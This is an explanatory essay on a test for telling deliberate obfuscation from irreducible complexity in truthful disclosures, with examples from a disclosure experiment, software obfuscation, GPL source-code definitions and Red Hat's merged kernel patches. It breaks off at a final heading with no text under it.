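# Telling obfuscation from irreducible complexity: the cheapest-available-presentation test

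## What the test asks

The cheapest-available-presentation test is a rule for deciding whether a truthful disclosure is hard to understand because its sender chose a hard form or because the truth is complicated however anyone puts it. Under the test, a disclosure counts as obfuscating if its sender could have supplied a much easier version, with the same content, with little extra effort or expense.

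The question comes up wherever one party owes another information: a company reporting to its shareholders, a lender explaining a refusal, an agency releasing records, a mathematician publishing a proof. Such a disclosure can be true without informing anybody. In *Relevance Theory*, an account of how hearers work out what speakers mean, Wilson and Sperber (2004) imagine a guest named Mary who is allergic to chicken and rings her host to ask what is on the menu. The host could truthfully answer "We are serving chicken". He could also truthfully answer that either they are serving chicken or 7² − 3 is not 46. Since 7² − 3 is 46, the answers are logically equivalent and Mary can draw the same conclusions from both, but the longer one makes her do some arithmetic and a step of logic first. A reader with one free evening may learn nothing from two hundred pages written this way, even if every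 sentence is true.

Difficulty alone is poor evidence of a trick, however. Ken Adams, who writes about the drafting of contracts, separates the two things in Adams Drafting's *Complexity Versus Obfuscation in Contracts*. Some contracts are long because they deal with new legal risks or unusual deal terms, and some need specialist training to read at all. Adams calls that complexity. He keeps the word obfuscation for the muddle that arises when lawyers copy old wording without asking what it does, and he does not suppose any malice behind it. (Whether a sender must mean to hide something is a separate question; the test in its basic form concerns only what the sender could have supplied.)

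### The statement

The *sender* discloses something and the *receiver* has to understand it. The *content* is what the receiver has a right, or good reason, to expect to learn from the disclosure. A *presentation* is a particular way of expressing that content, such as a text, table, program or proof. The *extraction cost* is the time, effort or computation a given receiver needs to get the content out of a given presentation.

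The work needed to extract the same content can vary enormously with how it is presented. The economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon, in *On the Forms of Mental Representation* (1978), illustrated this with a rectangle ABCD, twice as long as it is high. A line EF cuts it into two squares, and a diagonal AC cuts it into two triangles. To find out whether the two lines cross inside the rectangle, someone with only a verbal description and the axioms of geometry must prove a theorem. Someone with the coordinates of the six points can solve a pair of simultaneous equations, and someone with a drawing can see the answer. Simon called these three representations informationally equivalent, because a reader could construct any of them from any other without loss, but not computationally equivalent, because they require very different amounts of work to reach the same answer.

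With these terms the test runs as follows. A presentation *m* is obfuscating for a receiver *R* if there is some other presentation *m′* that meets all of these conditions:

- *m′* has the same content as *m*;
- supplying *m′* would cost the sender at most *k* more than supplying *m*;
- *m′* would save *R* at least *r* in extraction cost.

If S is the sender's cost of supplying a presentation and E is the receiver's effort in extracting its content, the last two conditions are S(*m′*) − S(*m*) ≤ *k* and E(*m*) − E(*m′*) ≥ *r*. The two thresholds need not share a unit, so *k* may be a sum of money and *r* a number of hours. But a single *m′* has to meet every condition. A cheap leaflet that omits half the facts and a clear, full account that would be far too expensive do not together show that an easier version was available.

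### A thousand names and a thousand digits

Suppose a sender must give a receiver the names of 1,000 licence holders, and the receiver wants to check whether one person is among them. The sender prints the list in shuffled order. Larkin and Simon (1987) point out in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* that a reader has to search a list without an index item by item. If the name is on the list and equally likely to be in any position, the receiver finds it after checking about 500 names on average.

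The receiver of an alphabetical list can open it at the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat with what remains. A thousand names shrink to 500, then 250, then 125, and the search ends within ten looks, which is enough for any list of up to 1,023 names. According to a University of Washington lecture (2003), searching N items one by one takes about N/2 steps, while the halving search takes about log₂ N. The gap widens as lists grow, and for a million names it is 500,000 looks against 20.

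Sorting 1,000 names takes a computer well under a second. If the receiver takes one second to check each name, the alphabetical list saves them about 490 seconds, or just over eight minutes. If *k* is one minute of the sender's time and *r* is five minutes of the receiver's, the shuffled list is obfuscating. It would not be if *r* were ten minutes, even though the list, the sender and the receiver would be the same.

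Nobody can apply the test until its thresholds are set. Without a ceiling on *k*, nearly every difficult document would count as obfuscating, since a sender with unlimited money could hire a tutor for each reader. If *k* were zero, a sender could avoid the charge by citing the half-second that sorting takes. The right figure may also depend on the size of the audience. Sorting once helps every later reader, so it seems fair to ask more of a sender with ten thousand readers than of a sender with one.

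The threshold *r* sets a minimum saving. Without it, every clumsy sentence would count as obfuscation, since almost any page could be slightly clearer. The saving can be measured as a difference or as a ratio. Computer scientists who study software obfuscation, the deliberate rewriting of programs so that rivals cannot follow them, have used a ratio. Collberg, Thomborson and Low, in *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (1997), define the "potency" of a rewriting as the complexity of the new program divided by that of the old, minus one. If we use the number of looks to measure complexity, shuffling the 1,000 names has a potency of 500/10 − 1, or 49. Shuffling a list of 40 names still has a potency of about 3, but adds only about fifteen seconds to the reader's search. A difference seems the better measure for disclosures, because the receiver loses time.

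The test also has to specify the receiver. The order of the shuffled names makes no difference to someone who can search them in a computer file, or to someone who has to read all 1,000 anyway. The reader's training matters too. In Larkin and Simon's example, a person who reads Russian fluently in Cyrillic letters and English in Roman ones will struggle with Russian in Roman letters, despite knowing both the language and the alphabet. De Sutter (2025), in *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria*, makes a related criticism of the measures that Collberg and colleagues borrowed from software engineering. Counting lines or branches in a program leaves out what the reader knows, what tools they have and what they want to find. For example, a rival who wants one secret key from a program does not need to understand the rest of it.

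*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines the information in a message relative to a particular receiver. Let V be the set of prediction rules the receiver can use, Y the fact the receiver wants to know, and X the message. Then H(Y|∅) is the smallest expected error about Y that the receiver can achieve without the message, using only rules in V, and H(Y|X) is the smallest expected error with it. The usable information in the message is the difference, H(Y|∅) − H(Y|X). If V contains every possible rule, this equals Shannon's classical measure of information, which ignores the work of decoding. An encrypted letter and its plain text then carry equal information, but for an ordinary reader without the key, the usable information in the encrypted letter is close to zero.

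This also helps with "same content", the condition most likely to cause trouble. If two presentations had the same content only when the actual reader could get equally much out of both, no easier version would ever qualify, and the test could never detect obfuscation. Content therefore has to be compared by what a reader with unlimited time could get from each presentation, while effort has to be compared for the actual reader.

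Simon's informational equivalence is slightly too strict. Anyone can alphabetize the shuffled list, but nobody can recover the shuffled order from the alphabetical list, so the two are not strictly equivalent. That loss is harmless if the order meant nothing. But if the names are patients waiting for a transplant, listed by their place in the queue, an alphabetical list would omit what most readers wanted unless the sender printed each patient's place beside the name. The *same-content condition* therefore requires that the easier version omit nothing the receiver was owed. Someone has to specify what was owed before applying the test, because the test cannot determine it.

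Suppose the receiver must memorise 1,000 random digits in order. If the sender sorted them, the receiver could memorise the result in a minute by learning how many times each of the ten digits appears, but sorting destroys the order, which is the content. Printing the digits in groups of four keeps the order and makes them easier to read, which may save some effort, though hardly enough to reach a sensible *r*. A short rule that generated the digits would save a great deal, but random digits almost never have one. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that there are too few short programs to describe most strings, so the chance that a random string of bits has a description at least *c* bits shorter than itself is below 2⁻ᶜ. The chance of saving even 20 bits, or about six digits, is less than one in a million.

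This is *irreducible complexity*, meaning that no presentation with the same content is much easier for that receiver. The sender of the digits has done nothing wrong, even though the receiver still faces a week of unpleasant work.

### In hand, makeable, merely existing

In many cases between the names and the digits, an easier version exists but the sender may not be able to obtain it. It helps to distinguish three grades of availability.

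An easier version is *in hand* if the sender already has it, even if providing it would cost some money. In *Public.Resource.org v. United States Internal Revenue Service* (2015), in the federal district court for northern California, the plaintiff asked the US tax agency for nine Form 990s, the annual returns of tax-exempt organisations. According to the court's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment*, nobody disputed that the agency had received and kept the forms in a machine-readable format, but its policy was to release only images of them. The agency objected that providing the machine-readable forms would cost $6,200, and the court ordered it to produce them within sixty days. The governing statute covers formats that an agency can readily reproduce without significant burden. That limit is a verbal equivalent of *k*, and $6,200 for nine forms evidently did not exceed it.

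An easier version is *makeable* if the sender does not have it yet but could produce it with a known amount of effort, as with the alphabetical list. In this case the result depends entirely on *k*. The European Union's Open Data Directive makes a similar distinction in its chapter on *Conditions for Re-use*. Public bodies must release their documents in any existing format, but they need not create or adapt documents where that would take "disproportionate effort, going beyond a simple operation". Sorting a list would presumably count as a simple operation, unlike retyping an archive.

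An easier version is *merely existing* if it exists but the sender has no known way to find it. For example, a theorem whose only known proof fills 500 pages may also have a ten-page proof that nobody has thought of. Writing out the short proof would take a morning once somebody knew it, but the effort of supplying a presentation has to include the effort of finding it. Otherwise, a mathematician could be accused of obfuscation for not giving a proof that nobody has found. For some kinds of easier version, such as the shortest description of a piece of data, no general method of finding them is possible.

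The remaining possibility is that no easier version exists, as with the random digits. Under the test, neither this sender nor one who had no way of finding an easier version is obfuscating. Passing the test therefore shows only that no easier version was available with reasonable effort. It doesn't show that the content is irreducibly complex, though senders have an obvious motive to claim that it does.

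The grades can differ between sender and receiver and can change over time, so a verdict applies to a particular sender and receiver at a particular time. Collberg and colleagues describe "one-way" rewritings of a program, such as replacing meaningful variable names with gibberish. Nobody can undo these with certainty from the rewritten program, because the information is gone, but the sender still has the original. De Sutter observes that once somebody publishes a tool for analysing programs, everyone can reuse it, and that machine learning can now reconstruct useful names where the originals are lost. A version that was unavailable one year may therefore be available the next, and a presentation that was hard to understand may stop being hard.

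### Where the parts come from

No single work states the test under this name. It is reconstructed from ideas in several fields, most of which were concerned with problems other than disclosure. Simon supplied the idea that two presentations can have the same content but take different amounts of effort to use. *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?* (2024) traces this idea to a dispute among psychologists in the 1970s about whether the mind contains anything like images.

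The closest formal precedent is Collberg and colleagues' definition of an obfuscating transformation as a change that turns one program into another with the same observable behaviour. Unlike this test, their comparison starts with the programmer's easy version and ends with the hard one the programmer wants. The programmer obfuscates openly, so the source of the difficulty is already known. "Cost" in their scheme means the extra time and memory that the rewritten program uses, rather than the effort of supplying the clear one.

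The idea that difficulty may be the sender's choice comes from the economics of accounting. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) uses one model to treat the noise in a company's report first as inherent in the information and then as something the company sets in advance. *Managers' Choice of Disclosure Complexity* (2023) describes a manager whose private information determines which messages are feasible. A complex, uninformative message counts as obfuscation when the manager picks it over an informative one. This is close to the test, but the rejected message tells investors more, whereas the test requires an alternative that tells them the same thing more easily. American product-liability law also compares what was chosen with an alternative. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the foreseeable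 harm.

Wilson and Sperber explain why a receiver might feel wronged. On their account, anyone who openly addresses an audience invites it to presume that the message is the most relevant one the speaker is willing and able to produce, and needless effort makes a message less relevant. The test keeps "able" but drops "willing" because it is meant to catch senders who could easily have been clearer but preferred not to be.

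## A laboratory game in which the simple report costs nothing

Outsiders can rarely observe how hard it would have been for a sender to produce a simpler report, so someone who suspects a company of burying bad news usually can't show that a plainer version was available. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, avoided this problem with a laboratory game in which the plain report took no extra effort and everyone knew it. Senders had to report a single number truthfully and could choose only how many pieces to break it into.

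The three economists ran 29 main sessions at Harvard Business School with 294 people, none older than 25. Each session had 30 rounds. In each round the computer paired people anonymously, made one of them the sender at random, and showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. The sender then picked a report length from 1 to 20. At length 1, the receiver saw the secret number itself. At any greater length, the receiver saw that many whole numbers between −10 and 10, which the computer drew at random to add up to the secret number. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the number, without paper or a calculator. If time ran out, the computer entered a random guess. After each round both players learned the secret number, the report length, the guess and their own payoff.

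Receivers earned most for an exact guess and senders for a high one. If *b* is the secret number and *a* the guess, the payoffs were:

- receiver: 110 − 20 × |(*b* − *a*)/2|¹·⁴
- sender: 110 − 20 × |(10 − *a*)/2|¹·⁴

Payoffs were in experimental units, with 150 units worth $1, and everyone also received $5 for turning up. The sender's payoff did not depend on the secret number, so every sender always wanted a guess of 10.

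### One report worked by hand

Suppose the secret number is 3 and the sender chooses length 20. The receiver might see this:

7, −4, 9, −10, 2, 6, −8, 5, −1, −7, 10, −3, 4, −9, 8, −6, 1, −5, 3, 1

The running total goes 7, 3, 12, 2, 4, 10, 2, 7, 6, −1, 9, 6, 10, 1, 9, 3, 4, −1, 2 and finally 3. A receiver who guesses 3 earns 110 units, and the sender loses 6. A receiver who overlooks the minus sign on the ninth number gets 5 instead. That guess earns the receiver 90 units and the sender 38, so the slip is worth 44 units, or about 29 cents, to the sender.

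The opposite slip hurts the sender slightly more. If the receiver reads the final 1 as −1 and guesses 1, the sender's payoff falls from −6 to −54, a loss of 48. So if arithmetic errors were equally likely in both directions, a long report would not be worthwhile for a sender with a 3. The sender gains only if guesses tend to be too high. At the bottom of the scale, every error is upwards because nobody can guess lower than 1.

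### What senders and receivers did

Across 4,410 reports, senders used five numbers or fewer 43 percent of the time and 15 or more 38 percent of the time. The most common choice was the plain number (29 percent), followed by the maximum of 20 (25 percent). Senders with lower numbers tended to write much longer reports. Those with a 1 used 15 or more numbers 73 percent of the time, compared with only 9 percent for those with a 10. Senders with a 5 were split, choosing long reports 39 percent of the time and short ones 34 percent.

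Receivers missed by 0.2 on average after short reports and by 1.1 after long ones. When the report was long, the secret number averaged 3.7 and the guess averaged 4.2. Some of that gap comes from the time limit. Nearly 10 percent of receivers who faced 20 numbers ran out of time, and the computer's random guesses for them averaged well above the typical secret number. But among receivers who answered in time, the average guess after a long report was still 4.1.

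Long reports earned senders more when the news was bad. Jin and colleagues compared senders' earnings with what they would have earned if receivers had always known the truth, on a scale that sets the lowest possible payoff at zero. By that measure, senders with a 2 earned 71 percent more and senders with a 3 earned 16 percent more, while senders with a 10 earned 4 percent less. The 71 percent gain was only about 18 units, or 12 cents a round.

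Under the cheapest-available-presentation test, the 20-number reports are clearly obfuscating. They determine the same whole number as a single-number report, so the same-content condition holds. The easier version was available, since the sender had just read the single number on the screen and could send it at no extra cost. Receivers who answered in time took 9 seconds on average with a single number and 43 seconds with 20, so the long report is obfuscating for any *r* up to about 34 seconds, even when *k* is zero. A report of two numbers took no longer than a report of one, so it isn't obfuscating for any positive *r*. The few senders who broke a 10 into 20 pieces also count as obfuscating, even though they put themselves at a disadvantage.

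However, time understates the burden here. Receivers had only 60 seconds, and those who might have needed two minutes made mistakes instead. When receivers have a deadline, a measure of how hard the information is to extract has to include their errors as well as their time.

### Why honest senders should have driven out the long reports

Economic theory predicts that almost nobody would send a long report in this game. The *unravelling* argument behind this prediction comes from work around 1980 on sellers who can prove the quality of their goods or stay silent. Jin and colleagues adapt the economist Paul Milgrom's version.

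Suppose that only senders with a 1, 2 or 3 use long reports, and that receivers know this. A receiver who sees a long report will then never guess above 3, and will sometimes guess lower because the sum is uncertain. The sender with a 3 does better by showing the 3 plainly. Once that sender switches to a simple report, a long report can only mean 1 or 2, so the sender with a 2 switches as well. A long report now means 1, and the sender with a 1 has nothing to gain or lose by sending it. If all ten types start out with long reports, they switch for the same reason, starting with the sender who has a 10 and working down.

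If markets worked this way, readers would have little need for a test of obfuscation, because every sender but the worst would choose the simplest form that the content allowed, and any remaining difficulty would be necessary. But Montero and Sheth (2019) point out in *Naivety about hidden information* that silence unravels only if the information is verifiable and easy to disclose, and if receivers are extremely sceptical about whatever a sender withholds. In this game, receivers would have to guess 1 whenever they saw a long report.

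Receivers came nowhere near that. It would not have served them well either, since many long reports came from senders with a 4 or more. A long report, unlike silence, also gives the receiver evidence. Someone who adds up 20 numbers and gets 7 has evidence for a 7, and would have to ignore it to guess 1.

Practice did not fix this. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News* (2015) reports an earlier game by the same three economists, Jin, Luca and Martin, in which senders could withhold their number altogether and repeated feedback moved play towards full disclosure. In the complexity game, both senders and receivers learned from feedback. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, the average report from senders with a 10 shrank from 5.8 numbers to 2.5, as the theory predicts, but the average from senders with a 1 grew from 14.5 to 16. Receivers' average error on long reports fell only from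 1.3 to 1.0. In separate sessions without feedback, their errors on long reports were about as large as in the main sessions.

Partial unravelling is the usual result in laboratory experiments. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann review the experiments on voluntary disclosure and report that players with middling information conceal it too. They also consider whether people reason through too few of the steps. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* extends the earlier silence game to senders with several attributes, on the idea that receivers may interpret omissions more easily when they see other facts disclosed.

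### Naive about senders or overconfident about sums

Receivers who guess too high after long reports may be naive and not realise that long reports tend to carry bad news, or they may realise it but trust their own addition too much. To compare these explanations, Jin and colleagues modelled a receiver who faces a long report. The receiver starts with beliefs *F*(*b*) about the secret number *b* behind such reports, and adds up the figures to get a sum *x*, which equals *b* plus an error. Bayes' rule then gives each candidate *b* a probability proportional to *F*(*b*) × *G*(*x* − *b*), where *G* is the distribution of errors. The receiver makes the guess with the highest expected payoff, apart from a 7 percent chance of guessing at random out of confusion.

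The economists estimated *G* from a separate arithmetic test. After the game, 160 of the players added up four sets of 20 numbers, with no sender involved and $4 at stake on one set chosen at random. About a third got all four sums right, and the average was 2.7 correct. The estimated chance of an exact sum was 72.5 percent.

A rough calculation shows how much a receiver in the model should trust a sum. Of the 1,665 long reports in the main sessions, about 320 came from senders with a 2 and about 57 from senders with a 9. If, for simplicity, wrong sums are spread evenly over the 18 possible errors, a receiver who reaches a sum of 2 should be 92 percent sure of it. One who reaches 9 should be only 63 percent sure, because so many of the other reports could have produced a 9 by mistake. With these payoffs, the receiver who reaches 9 should guess 8.

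A naive receiver, who thinks all ten secret numbers equally likely, is 84 percent sure of the 9 and guesses 9. An overconfident receiver, who knows exactly what senders do but believes that 90 percent of their own sums are right, is 85 percent sure and also guesses 9. Because the two biases produce the same guess, it is hard to tell them apart by watching people play.

The full model has the same problem. The table shows how much guesses exceeded the secret number on average after long reports, excluding receivers who ran out of time. A fit closer to zero is better.

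| | Secret number 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–10 | Fit (mean log-likelihood) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual guesses | 0.77 | 0.10 | −0.89 | |
| Model with accurate beliefs | 0.71 | −0.18 | −1.66 | −1.553 |
| Model with naive receivers | 0.87 | 0.09 | −0.82 | −1.294 |
| Model with overconfident receivers | 0.75 | 0.02 | −0.90 | −1.272 |

Either bias explains the players' guesses much better than accurate beliefs do, and the two explain them about equally well. The 2018 paper therefore relies on the players' stated beliefs to distinguish them. After the last round, players were asked what they thought senders had done, and their answers implied that the secret number behind long reports averaged 2.5. The true average was 3.7, so these answers were too suspicious, yet the players had guessed 4.2 on average. On the arithmetic test, 72.5 percent believed they had got at least three of the four sums right,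 but 64 percent had.

This is fair evidence against naivety, though the players answered only after the game and earned nothing for accuracy. The evidence for overconfidence also has a gap, since the players who most overrated their arithmetic did not make significantly larger mistakes in the game. People may also have a suspicion but fail to use it while they are busy adding. Jin and colleagues tested a version of that idea and found that it added little once their model included overconfidence, but a later experiment on a different task makes it hard to dismiss. In *Model Uncertainty*, Musolff and Zimmermann (2025) asked people to value a company without knowing which of two models of its value was correct. When the models were complex, people acted as if there were no uncertainty about which was correct, even though their stated beliefs still reflected it. They were also more confident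 that they had acted well.

The economists have changed their explanation of the receivers' mistakes over the years, and their latest wording fits the evidence better than the earlier versions. In a conference abstract, also called *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) inferred that receivers were "not fully attentive to complex reports". In both 2018 versions of the working paper, they said that receivers understood the senders' strategy and attributed the mistakes to overconfidence. In the abstract of the journal article, *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2022) say only that the mistakes "could be driven by" naivety or overconfidence, and no longer say that receivers understood the strategy.

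The test gives the same result under either explanation, but the remedy may differ. Warning people that complicated reports tend to hide bad news would help naive receivers, but it would do little for those who already believe this and trust their own sums anyway. A rule requiring the plain number would protect both groups.

### What a real sender could say in reply

Jin and colleagues' game leaves out most of the defences a real sender could offer for a complex report, most obviously the cost of producing a simpler one. Their senders typed one number whichever report they chose, whereas a lender with a 40-page contract may have to pay lawyers to write a shorter one that is still accurate. The experiment shows that people will choose a harder form when an easier one is free and the news is bad. It does not measure how often real senders have such a choice, or how many would still choose the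 harder form if the plain one were slightly cheaper or more expensive.

The content was also just a whole number between 1 and 10, with no exceptions or footnotes, so nobody could object that the short report left something out. Company reports are less clear-cut. Aghamolla and Smith (2022) observe in *Strategic complexity in disclosure* that managers sometimes use complex reports to inform investors as well as to obscure.

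Finally, each report had only one reader, who was not allowed a calculator. A calculator would have cut the extra half-minute to the time it takes to key in 20 numbers, and would probably have prevented most of the errors. Real disclosures often reach both an analyst with a spreadsheet and a pensioner working by hand. The test may then give a different result for each, unless the analyst publishes the total.

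## Source code and court documents held in a more usable form

In the laboratory game, everyone knew that a plain report was available because the rules guaranteed it. Outside the laboratory, the best evidence that an easier version exists is often the version the sender uses for its own work. If a company's programmers edit a readable file and send everyone else an unreadable one, nobody needs to estimate how much work a readable file would have taken. Free-software licences and the rules for exchanging documents in American lawsuits both rely on this comparison.

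### What counts as source code

Programmers write software as *source code*, text that other programmers can read and change. A program called a compiler translates it into *object code* for the machine to run. The GNU General Public License, or GPL, lets anyone copy and alter the programs it covers, including Linux, but anyone who passes such a program on must also make its source code available. A distributor who resented this duty could supply the code on paper, or with every name in it replaced by gibberish. The licence therefore needs a definition of source code that rules out such evasions.

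Version 2 of *The GNU General Public License*, from the Free Software Foundation, defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". The foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* keeps those words and adds that object code is any non-source form. The glossary entry *Source code* (2025), from the security group OpenSSF, adopts the phrase as a general definition.

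This definition compares the forms in which somebody could change the program, and it sets no limit on how hard the code may be to read. Tangled code still counts as source if nobody has a better version to edit. A printed listing probably doesn't count, however readable it is, because few people would choose to edit a program from paper. The definition leaves open whose preference decides.

*The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), the Open Source Initiative's list of conditions for calling software open source, requires the version of the code that a programmer would choose to work on when changing the program. The same clause bars deliberately obfuscated source, so the sender's purpose matters as well as the state of the file. It also bars the output of preprocessors and translators, programs that turn one form of code into another. That condition concerns only where a file came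 from, so it excludes machine-made code even if a reader could follow it.

### Red Hat's single archive

Red Hat sells Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL), a version of the Linux operating system, with years of support. Its programmers take the *kernel*, the core of the system, from the public Linux project and make many changes to it, each recorded in a file called a *patch*. By convention, Linux companies ship the untouched public code, their patches, and a script that applies the patches in order. When Red Hat released RHEL 6 in late 2010, however, it shipped the kernel source as a single archive with all the patches already applied.

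Maximilian Attems, who worked on the kernel for Debian, another version of Linux, complained that Red Hat was shipping the code "in obfuscated form" and that this clashed with the spirit of the GPL. He said outsiders could "only mildly guess" which patches had gone in, a remark Dissociated Press reprinted in a 2023 history of the affair. *Red Hat's "Obfuscated" Kernel Source* reports that the editor of the Linux news site LWN downloaded one of the packages and confirmed the change. Corbet (2011) added in LWN's *Weekly Edition for March 10, 2011* that the build script still contained a long list of patch titles but nothing else that would help recover the patches.

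Suppose two patches are merged into one file. One fixes a crash by changing lines 12 and 340, and the other speeds up start-up by changing lines 15 and 900. An outsider who compares the merged file with the public original finds four changed lines and no indication of which belong together. Four lines can be grouped in 15 ways, and ten lines in 115,975. Most of those groupings would make no sense, and the patch titles would rule out others, but a kernel has far more than ten changed lines. If both patches changed the same line, the intermediate version of that line is lost.

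Separate patches also let programmers trace a fault by repeatedly halving the set of patches that could have caused it. If one of 1,000 patches introduced the fault, they can build the kernel with the first 500 applied, check whether the fault is there, and continue halving until they find the patch, in ten builds. They can't do this with one merged archive because it gives them no intermediate versions to build. In the LWN discussion *Introducing RedPatch (Ksplice Blog)* (2012), a reader called jrn mentioned this kind of search as a reason for wanting the patches separated.

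Red Hat did not deny that it had made the change on purpose. Its chief technology officer, Brian Stevens, wrote on the company's blog in March 2011 that rivals used to build their own versions of Linux but now offered Red Hat's customers support for RHEL. "Frankly, our response is to compete," he wrote. Only paying customers would get the itemised patches, which matched articles in the company's database of known problems. Stevens also pointed out that Red Hat routinely submitted its fixes to the public Linux project. According to Corbet, the company argued that most of the remaining patches were useless to outsiders because the RHEL kernel mixed features from several Linux versions and resembled nobody else's. Some maintainers of the public kernels still said that the change made their work harder.

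The separate patches plainly count as available under the cheapest-available-presentation test. Red Hat had shipped them with earlier releases and was still giving them to customers, so including them for everyone would have taken almost no labour. Doing so might have lost Red Hat some business, but lost business cannot count towards *k*, the extra cost that the test allows as an excuse. If it did, the test would excuse any sender who profits from a reader's confusion, including the senders in the laboratory game, who would have earned less by reporting a low number plainly.

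Whether Red Hat owed anyone the patches is harder to settle. If it owed only the kernel's code, the archive was enough, because it contained all of the code in ordinary readable files. If it also owed an account of what it had changed and why, the archive was incomplete, and Red Hat was withholding information as much as obfuscating it. Most of the argument in 2011 was about this question, though the participants put it in terms of the licence.

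### A preferred form or a usable one

Jake Edge, in the same LWN edition, thought that Red Hat was complying with the GPL. He granted that the company's own developers would prefer a Git repository, which records every change to a program, but he did not read the licence as requiring the form that the distributor's own staff prefer. Free-software projects had released plain archives for decades, and nobody had complained about the lack of access to Red Hat's repository while the company was still supplying separate patches.

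Kuhn (2011), in *Thoughts On GPL Compliance of Red Hat's Linux Distribution*, reached the same result from experience enforcing the licence. Kuhn agreed that the preferred form ought to be whatever makes further work easiest, but said that enforcement could not always achieve this. In practice, the sources had to be complete, and a skilled enough developer had to be able to use them without reverse engineering. Someone who can unpack the archive, compile it, install the result and find that it works like the distributed program has received what the licence requires. Kuhn also found a changelog inside the build script, which seemed enough to satisfy a separate clause on marking changes. Kuhn still considered it a moral failure to make collaboration difficult, though not a breach of the licence.

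The licence's word "preferred" calls for a comparison, so a usable file can fail if the sender has a better one. Kuhn instead describes a minimum, which a file can meet whatever else the sender has. The RHEL archive meets that minimum but arguably isn't the preferred form. A minimum is easier to enforce, since an enforcer can try to build the program without seeing inside the company. But it lets the sender keep the advantage of having a better form, as Red Hat was trying to do.

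Readers of LWN were still arguing about the comparison the following year. In *The git tree is the source code*, the reader branden (2012) held that the whole repository was the preferred form. Another reader, khim, replied that the Free Software Foundation, which created the GPL, had developed its own main programs for years in closed repositories and released only occasional archives. A third, donbarry, noted that the preferred form had changed as programmers' tools improved. That reply weakens khim's precedent somewhat, because an archive may have been about the best that anyone expected in the 1980s even if there is a better form now.

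Edge had predicted that a motivated group could reconstruct the patches by "a tedious and error-prone process", and the Ksplice team did so. Ksplice, which Oracle bought in July 2011, applied fixes to a running kernel without restarting the machine. Its engineers needed each fix separately so that they could skip irrelevant changes, such as a faster start-up. Artefacto (2012) quoted the team's explanation in a Slashdot post, *Oracle Makes Red Hat Kernel Changes Available As Broken-Out Patches*, and reported that the team had been separating Red Hat's changes since early 2011. Oracle published the results as RedPatch in November 2012. According to Linux Magazine's *Oracle Introduces RedPatch*, Oracle broke each release into small standalone changes and used matching changes from the public Linux project wherever possible.

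RedPatch shows that recovery was feasible but took a specialist team continuing work over many releases. Oracle's announcement, as Linux Magazine reported it, gave no figure for the hours, so the saving *r* remains unknown, though it was evidently small enough for a large competitor to bear. Red Hat's archive therefore hindered people without such a team more than it hindered Oracle, one of the obvious targets. Once Oracle published its work, others could use it for free, but only while somebody maintained it. In December 2020, a participant in the mailing-list discussion *Balancing the needs around the RHEL platform* found that the latest addition to RedPatch was about three years old.

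### The developer who likes unreadable code

The Red Hat case does not settle what "preferred" means when a sender sincerely works with a form that everyone else dislikes. Programs for web browsers are often *minified*, which means a tool has removed comments and spaces and shortened the names so that the file downloads faster. The minified program runs exactly as before but is very hard to edit.

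Most such cases can be settled by checking which form the sender normally works with. A Debian mailing-list discussion in 2004 considered code in which every variable had a name like v1 or v2. Bruce Perens said that people generally produced such code with a program and didn't use it for their own work, so it was not the preferred form. Another participant objected that the phrase "preferred form" belonged only to the GPL and not to Debian's founding document. Glenn Maynard, in *Re: Obfuscated source*, defended the GPL's definition as a general measure of what counts as source, partly because it gave the right result here.

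danq.me's *Minification vs the GPL* presents a case designed to defeat this approach. Its author, Dan Q, imagines taking over a slow, GPL-licensed library called TheseusJS and releasing a faster version. Dan fixes a bug and removes the comments, which are available on a website anyway. The next release removes unnecessary spaces. The one after that shortens the internal names, so that an 85-letter function name becomes the single letter d. Dan knows the code well by now and is happy to edit it like this. A developer then objects that Dan is no longer supplying source code, and Dan replies that the condensed form is the one Dan prefers.

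Dan instinctively feels that this is allowed. But if Dan had run the original through a minifying tool and deleted the readable copy, it would feel like a violation, even if the resulting file were identical. Dan admits to feeling hypocritical about judging the same code differently because of how it was made.

A test based on the sender's habit distinguishes the two cases, because the developer who condenses code by hand really edits the condensed file, whereas the typical user of a minifying tool goes back to the readable one. Habit is also fairly hard to fake for long, since a programmer who pretends to prefer unreadable code has to keep editing it. But the test allows a programmer with an unusual tolerance for unreadable code to impose the same burden on everyone else. A programmer can also pass it by deleting the readable copy and getting used to the condensed one.

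An objective standard would depend on what programmers in general would choose, as the Open Source Definition appears to do. Dan's file would fail this standard however he made it, since hardly anyone would rather work with the name d than a descriptive name, even a silly one. This standard protects recipients better than the habit standard, but it is harder to apply when programmers in general would prefer a version that no longer exists.

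The cheapest-available-presentation test removes some of the apparent hypocrisy. Its verdict depends on both the file and what else the sender could supply, so identical files from different senders can get different verdicts. In Dan's story, deleting the readable copy would make little difference, because anyone can download TheseusJS again. The hand-condensed version does only slightly better on the test at first, because Dan could perhaps restore the old names and repeat one bug fix in an afternoon. After ten years of new features written directly in the condensed style, there would be no readable version to restore, and somebody would have to invent hundreds of names and explanations. The code might be just as unpleasant on both dates, but only the early release would clearly be obfuscating.

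If the sender has destroyed the only readable copy, the test needs to cover what was available just before the deletion. Otherwise a sender could easily evade the test by deleting that copy.

Dan also raises a case in which the sender never had the readable version. Someone receives a minified library with a web address for the full source, makes a small fix directly in the minified file, and runs a public service with it. The library's licence, the AGPL (a relative of the GPL), entitles the service's users to the source. Dan thinks it would be absurd to call this a violation, though somebody could argue that it is one. The sender could make a readable version by downloading the full source and repeating the fix there, so the test's answer depends on how long that would take and whether the address still works.

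### Documents as the other side keeps them

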